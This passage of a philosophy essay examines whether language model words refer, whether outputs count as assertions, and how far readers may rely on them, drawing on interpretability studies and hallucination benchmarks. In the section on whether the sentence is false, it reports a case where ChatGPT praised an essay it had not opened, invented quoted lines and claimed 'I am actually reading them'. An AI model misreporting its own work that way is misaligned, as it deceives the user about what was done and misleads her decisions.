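Every model made some basic mistakes, though fewer when Holliday and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. Even the best models made errors with "might" and "must" and gave logically inconsistent judgments. For example, "Sue might not have been there" and "It's not the case that Sue must have been there" imply each other, so a consistent reasoner would give the same verdict on two arguments that differ only in which of these sentences is a premise. On some complex conditionals, almost all the models also gave answers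 that did not match reported human judgments. This result is less secure than the inconsistencies because Holliday and colleagues took the human judgments from the literature in philosophy, logic and linguistics and did not test people themselves.

The scores are for models from 2024 and earlier. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) still cites them and calls for more work on conditionals and modals. On reasoning more generally, Millière and Buckner report that the best LMs now solve advanced competition math problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

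Across the patterns, a model's rate of yes answers for invented words correlated at 0.85 with its rate for ordinary words, which suggests that the models were responding largely to logical form. "Flugel" refers to nothing and has no history of use, yet a model can reason correctly about flugels. Such success is some evidence that the model understands "if" and "not", words the argument about Peano does not cover, but it is no evidence that the names it uses refer.

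### Inside the models

A model might give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so it helps to look at how it produces them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three levels of it and argue that researchers have found signs of each:

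1. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in images. When the pattern was artificially strong, the model brought up the bridge constantly, even in answer to a question about the most caloric food at McDonald's.
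2. State-of-the-world understanding connects facts and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, and could read off almost perfectly whether the square was empty or whose piece was on it. When they edited this internal board, the model chose moves that fitted the edited position.
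3. Principled understanding replaces a stock of memorized cases with a rule. Nanda and colleagues also trained a small model to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorized its examples and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

The third case is the most striking, because Nanda and colleagues could work out what the rule was. The model had turned each number *a* into an angle, *a*/113 of a full circle, and it added the angles using trigonometric identities such as

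cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Turning through 55 steps and then 71 takes you once round the circle and 13 steps further, which gives the remainder without any division. The model did this on several circles at once, turning at different speeds, because combining them distinguished the right answer more clearly from the others.

Beckmann and Queloz do not think any of this closely resembles human understanding. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 ran several mechanisms in parallel. One estimated that the sum was around 92, while others worked out its last digit and its last two digits, and together they gave 95. People need simple principles because they have little working memory, but an LM can use a large, untidy collection of tricks. Beckmann and Queloz therefore doubt that every kind of understanding requires simplicity. That seems right as long as the tricks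 also work in new cases, which they sometimes don't. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly until researchers introduced valid but unusual detours. The street map implicit in its predictions contained many streets that could not exist.

The Othello and addition findings also come from small models trained on a single task, so they show what this kind of network can learn more than what a given chatbot has learned. A later Othello result separates competence from history. A model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether its picture of the game was coherent, while one trained on human championship games failed them. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that this is because random play covers more positions. If anything, the championship records have the richer history of people using "E3"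 to refer to a square, but the model trained on them had the worse picture of the board.

### What newer models can do

Since Mandelkern and Linzen's paper appeared, many LMs have begun to take images as well as text, and Chen and colleagues mention robots that run on LMs and carry out physical tasks. Unlike the octopus, a model that acts can find out the results of its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an LM that deletes a file and then can no longer open it, which gives it feedback on its use of "delete". They think this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and they know of no test of whether acting changes the model's internal representations.

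Success in mathematics is another kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner mention competition problems that require proofs, not just answers. They warn that success on a test can mislead if the training text included its problems or similar ones, but they also point out that LMs demonstrably produce text that isn't in their training data.

A comparison from Chen and colleagues helps show why new cases matter. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other computes it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*². On one test, the table gets 83 percent right and the formula only 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only the formula gives an answer for a time that isn't in the table. Similarly, a model that proves something it has never seen proved cannot be looking the proof up. If understanding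 is a matter of what a system can do, this is good evidence that the model understands some mathematics.

The argument about reference doesn't depend on this evidence or provide it. Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning applies to the name "Peano" in a correct proof just as it would if the name came from a much weaker model that had learned from similar text but got every theorem wrong.

A skeptic could reply that a new problem may still closely resemble old ones, and that the model is only filling gaps between memorized examples. The small model that learned to add shows that this kind of network can go from memorizing to using a rule, but not that a chatbot has done so for any given problem.

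The skeptic can support this by pointing to how uneven LMs' abilities have been. GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Other models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. Van Duijn and colleagues, who report both results, say that later reasoning models do much better on tasks like the cipher, though the probability of the answer still affects them. They also point out that people overlook typos in predictable sentences. Millière and Buckner add that models that solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures are good evidence that a model's understanding is patchy and depends on its training text, but weaker evidence that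 it has none, since people also make mistakes about things they understand.

Finally, a skeptic might hold that understanding requires conscious experience. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to send out fluent replies, giving correct answers without understanding. If experience is what is missing, no proof or robot could show that an LM has it, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. Such a skeptic can still accept that an LM's words refer.

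## Whether the outputs are assertions or reliable claims about the world

Suppose a student asks an LM who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and the LM outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". When she later learns that Gödel proved it, she might complain that the sentence was false, that the LM told her something false, or that she should never have trusted it. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument bears mainly on whether the sentence was false. It has little bearing on whether the LM told her anything, and none on whether she should have trusted it.

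### Is the sentence false?

If "Peano" refers to Peano and the other words have their usual meanings, the sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's. If the words mean nothing, the sentence makes no claim that could be false.

Baggio and Murphy give a practical reason for wanting LMs' sentences to be true or false. If an LM writes a biography of Peano that mixes facts with mistakes, people need to be able to tell them apart, and they couldn't if "Peano" in the text referred to nobody. The sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" is false when a person writes it. If the same sentence from an LM means only what readers take it to mean, then whether it is false depends on the readers too, and checking the text becomes a dispute over how to interpret it. Baggio and Murphy think this is urgent because researchers now use LMs to summarize scientific literature. But their own position doesn't entirely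 avoid the problem. They deny that words refer at all, and hold that an LM's text can be true or false only relative to the judgments of our own language capacity, so its truth still depends largely on the reader.

Critics of LMs also need the outputs to be meaningful, because a sentence has to mean something to be false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised a piece it had not opened, attributed lines to her that she had not written, and wrote "I am actually reading them". The natural complaint is that this sentence was false. Stone and Stojnić add that calling a text meaningful does not endorse it, because meaning is "a low bar".

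None of this proves that the outputs are meaningful. Calling them false might be useful even if it is strictly mistaken, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is mistaken. They hold that words get their meaning from intentions that LMs lack, so they conclude that readers supply an *ersatz meaning*, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye call it, by pretending that a competent English speaker produced the text. Mallory (2023) had already made a similar proposal in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, calling the outputs "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful".

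A reader can still learn from such a text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and getting the reply "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. But the reply is relevant only if "bat" means the animal, and the reader is more likely to learn something by reading it that way, so she adopts that reading and forms a true belief.

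On the ersatz view, the sentence about Peano is false within the pretense, and since nearly every English reader will pretend the same thing, a fact-checker can carry on as before. It is harder to say what constrains the pretense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that, other things being equal, a reader should choose the interpretation that she can expect to benefit her knowledge most. But a reader who knows some history of logic could make the sentence true by taking "Peano" to stand for Gödel, and if she always reinterpreted names this way, she would never catch an LM in a mistake. The obvious reply is that she is pretending to read a competent English speaker, who would use "Peano" for Peano. That seems right, but then the pretense has to follow the established use of the name, and a defender of referentiality will ask why we should call it a pretense at all.

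Stone and Stojnić object that if a sentence had no meaning without a matching intention, much human language would be meaningless too. In one example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something. But the doctor did mean something by those words, so the example shows that a message can keep its meaning when it reaches the wrong person, not that words can have meaning when nobody meant anything by them. Slips of the tongue, which Stone and Stojnić also discuss, come closer to showing that. Somebody who tries to say "tennis racket" and says "tennis bat" has produced the word "bat" without intending to. Still, the speaker has plenty of other intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that those intentions make the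 slip English.

So whether the student's sentence is false, or false only in a pretense, depends on the dispute about intentions, but she ends up with a false belief either way.

### Did the LM assert it?

A sentence can be false without anyone asserting it. For example, an examiner who writes false answer choices for a multiple-choice test isn't lying.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for an LM to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and those who interact with it must be able to sanction it. The outputs of a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, have no descriptive function because they are supposed only to be likely continuations. For example, if the text so far is a transcript of a confused student's oral exam, "Peano" may be the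 right next word even if the answer is incorrect. Butlin and Viebahn accept that fine-tuning a model for correctness, that is, training it further for that purpose, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that nobody can sanction such a model.

On this account, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, sanction requires that other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and a model fine-tuned on human ratings is arguably sensitive to people's verdicts. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, and so little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them.

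They defend the requirement about interests with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. The example is persuasive about thermometers, but it is less clear that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests. It also can't explain a reading, defend it against an objection or take it back.

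Chatbots can do something like all of these, and Williams and Bayne count this as evidence that chatbots make assertions. They also point out that chatbots seem to switch between different uses of language. We worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it puts one in a short story we asked for. They weigh these points against the objections that chatbots don't fully understand their outputs, lack full beliefs and intentions, are poor at reasoning about other people's minds, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

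Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, proto-assertion. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She seems to be saying that she went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand the words and what her listener knows, and she doesn't guard her reputation for accuracy as an adult would. Williams and Bayne think that assertion develops gradually, and that a proto-asserter has only some of the features of assertion or has them only in part. They classify chatbots as proto-asserters, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in detail. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had argued in 2022 that asserting, like betting, doesn't come in degrees.

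The middle category describes chatbots well, since they have some of the features and lack others. But "proto" suggests an early stage, and we call the toddler's "zoo!" a proto-assertion partly because we know what she will be able to do in a few years. An LM isn't bound to develop in a comparable way. The category also leaves open whether anyone owes the student an apology. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, emphasizes that an assertion creates an obligation to a particular hearer. If you tell a friend that the sun is shining and it isn't, you owe that friend an excuse or an apology. Löhr argues that when a chatbot's output is false, there may be no suitable person or thing to owe its user the same. The situation is simpler when a person adopts the output. A teacher who copies the sentence about Peano into a handout has asserted it, and the class can complain to the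 teacher.

### The argument from cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present LMs cannot assert anything, and does so without relying on the claim that they lack beliefs. The argument uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for the kind of speech that at its best passes on knowledge by the speaker giving their word. In outline:

1. Assertion at its best is cooperative. The speaker has what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to take the listener's conversational goal properly into account and to act accordingly.
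2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, respect of this kind demands respect in return, since otherwise one party is freeloading.
3. We owe LMs nothing of the sort. If you walk away while a friend is in mid-sentence, you owe them an explanation, but you can close the browser tab on a chatbot's half-finished answer without wronging it.
4. So LMs have no discursive respect for us. They therefore can't speak cooperatively, and can't assert.

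The observation about the browser tab seems right for current chatbots, but it may have a different explanation. Almotahari suggests that we owe people discursive respect because its absence can hurt them, and that it can't hurt LMs. If so, an LM could be thoroughly disposed to serve its user's goals and we would still owe it no such respect. The lack of obligation would then be evidence that LMs can't be hurt, not that they ignore what we want to know. Almotahari could reply that a disposition which creates no obligation isn't *respect*. That is a fair use of the word, but then the argument no longer shows that anything is missing from how LMs answer questions.

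Almotahari also uses the argument against Mandelkern and Linzen. On this view, belonging to a linguistic community enables a speaker to speak cooperatively with its other members. LMs can't cooperate, so they don't belong to such a community, and their words don't inherit reference from one. This objection seems too strong. Almotahari accepts that very young children aren't cooperative speakers in the relevant sense, but a two-year-old who says "dog" surely belongs to a community of English speakers, and her word refers to dogs.

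### Mandelkern's own theory of assertion

Mandelkern defended an unusually low standard for assertion before he wrote about LMs. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) hold that you should say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion, and that belief requires little confidence. Many philosophers think instead that you should assert only what you know, or at least what you are justified in firmly believing.

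In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, a lottery has 2,000 tickets. Claire has bought 500, and 1,500 of her coworkers have one each. Asked who will win, a colleague says "It'll be Claire." They think this is a perfectly good answer, although it has only a one in four chance of being true. They explain this by a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness. "Claire will win" is risky, but it is far more informative than the certain but useless "Somebody will win," and no one else is as likely to win. On the view they favor, believing something means that your best guess about the question entails it. The acceptable level of risk varies with the context.

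In their most extreme case, a game show host asks in what year the Seven Years' War began. The contestant says that she doesn't know, only that it was in the 1700s. Told to guess, she says "The war started in 1760." There is nothing wrong with her saying this, even though she has just denied knowing it. Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind if someone calls this a guess rather than an assertion, but they use "assertion" for all communicative uses of declarative sentences. They say that anyone who wants a narrower class must define it without simply building in a stricter norm.

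Mandelkern and Dorst do not discuss LMs, so applying their theory to one goes beyond their own view. Applied this way, the theory removes one objection to treating LM outputs as assertions, which is that LMs are too often unsure or wrong. Suppose an LM gives Peano a 40 percent chance of having proved incompleteness and divides the rest among several other mathematicians. If the LM has beliefs in Mandelkern and Dorst's sense, it believes that Peano did it, and it may properly say so where guessing is acceptable. The assertion would be false, but the LM would have broken no rule by making it.

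Mandelkern and Dorst's theory still requires a belief, and whether LMs have beliefs remains disputed. We also can't infer an LM's best guess about who proved the theorem from the probabilities it assigns to words, because those are guesses about the text. In the transcript of the confused student's exam, "Peano" might be the most likely next word even if the same model, asked directly, would answer "Gödel".

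Even if an LM has no beliefs, it could still count as asserting if its output were a communicative use of a sentence, since people also assert things they don't believe when they lie. But it is hard to see how a sentence could have a communicative use unless somebody is communicating, so the theory doesn't settle whether the LM asserts anything. The theory also requires only that a proper assertion express a best guess, so establishing that the LM asserted the sentence would not give the student much reason to believe it.

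### May a reader rely on it?

The fact that an LM's words refer doesn't give a student reason to believe its answers. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano even in a false message, and an LM's would refer just as well in a false answer as in a true one. But she could rely on the outputs even if they aren't assertions. People learn the temperature from thermometers, and Almotahari allows that sufficiently reliable LMs could pass on knowledge roughly as the calls of macaques do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are testimony, and leave open how we get knowledge from them and whether mistaking them for assertions undermines our justification. It might, if the student believed a sentence only because she thought the LM was vouching for it. If she believed it because the LM has usually been right about this sort of question, the mistake seems harmless.

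So the reliability of LMs' claims depends on how often they are right and whether they hold back when they don't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests both with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question, so the firm's main index scores a wrong answer lower than an admission of ignorance. The firm also reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. In November 2025 the firm reported that all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

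Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly rather than declines. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 60 percent and the other a rate of 5 percent. Of the remaining 40 questions, the first model answers 24 wrongly and declines 16, while the second answers 2 wrongly and declines 38. More than a quarter of the first model's answers are therefore wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the second's. Both models give equally many correct answers, but a reader who can't check them should much prefer the second.

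A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero. In Artificial Analysis's results from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent. The questions are meant to be difficult, so models probably do better on most of what people ask them, including who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

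Mandelkern and Dorst's tradeoff helps to explain why guessing isn't always a fault. Artificial Analysis itself says that attempts that might fail can be useful in some work, such as coding, but that a model should never make up facts. The game show contestant did no harm by guessing 1760, because everyone had heard her say she didn't know. The student sees only a confident sentence and can't tell from its wording whether it is well supported or a guess. But if the name refers to Peano, she knows whose work to look up to check it.
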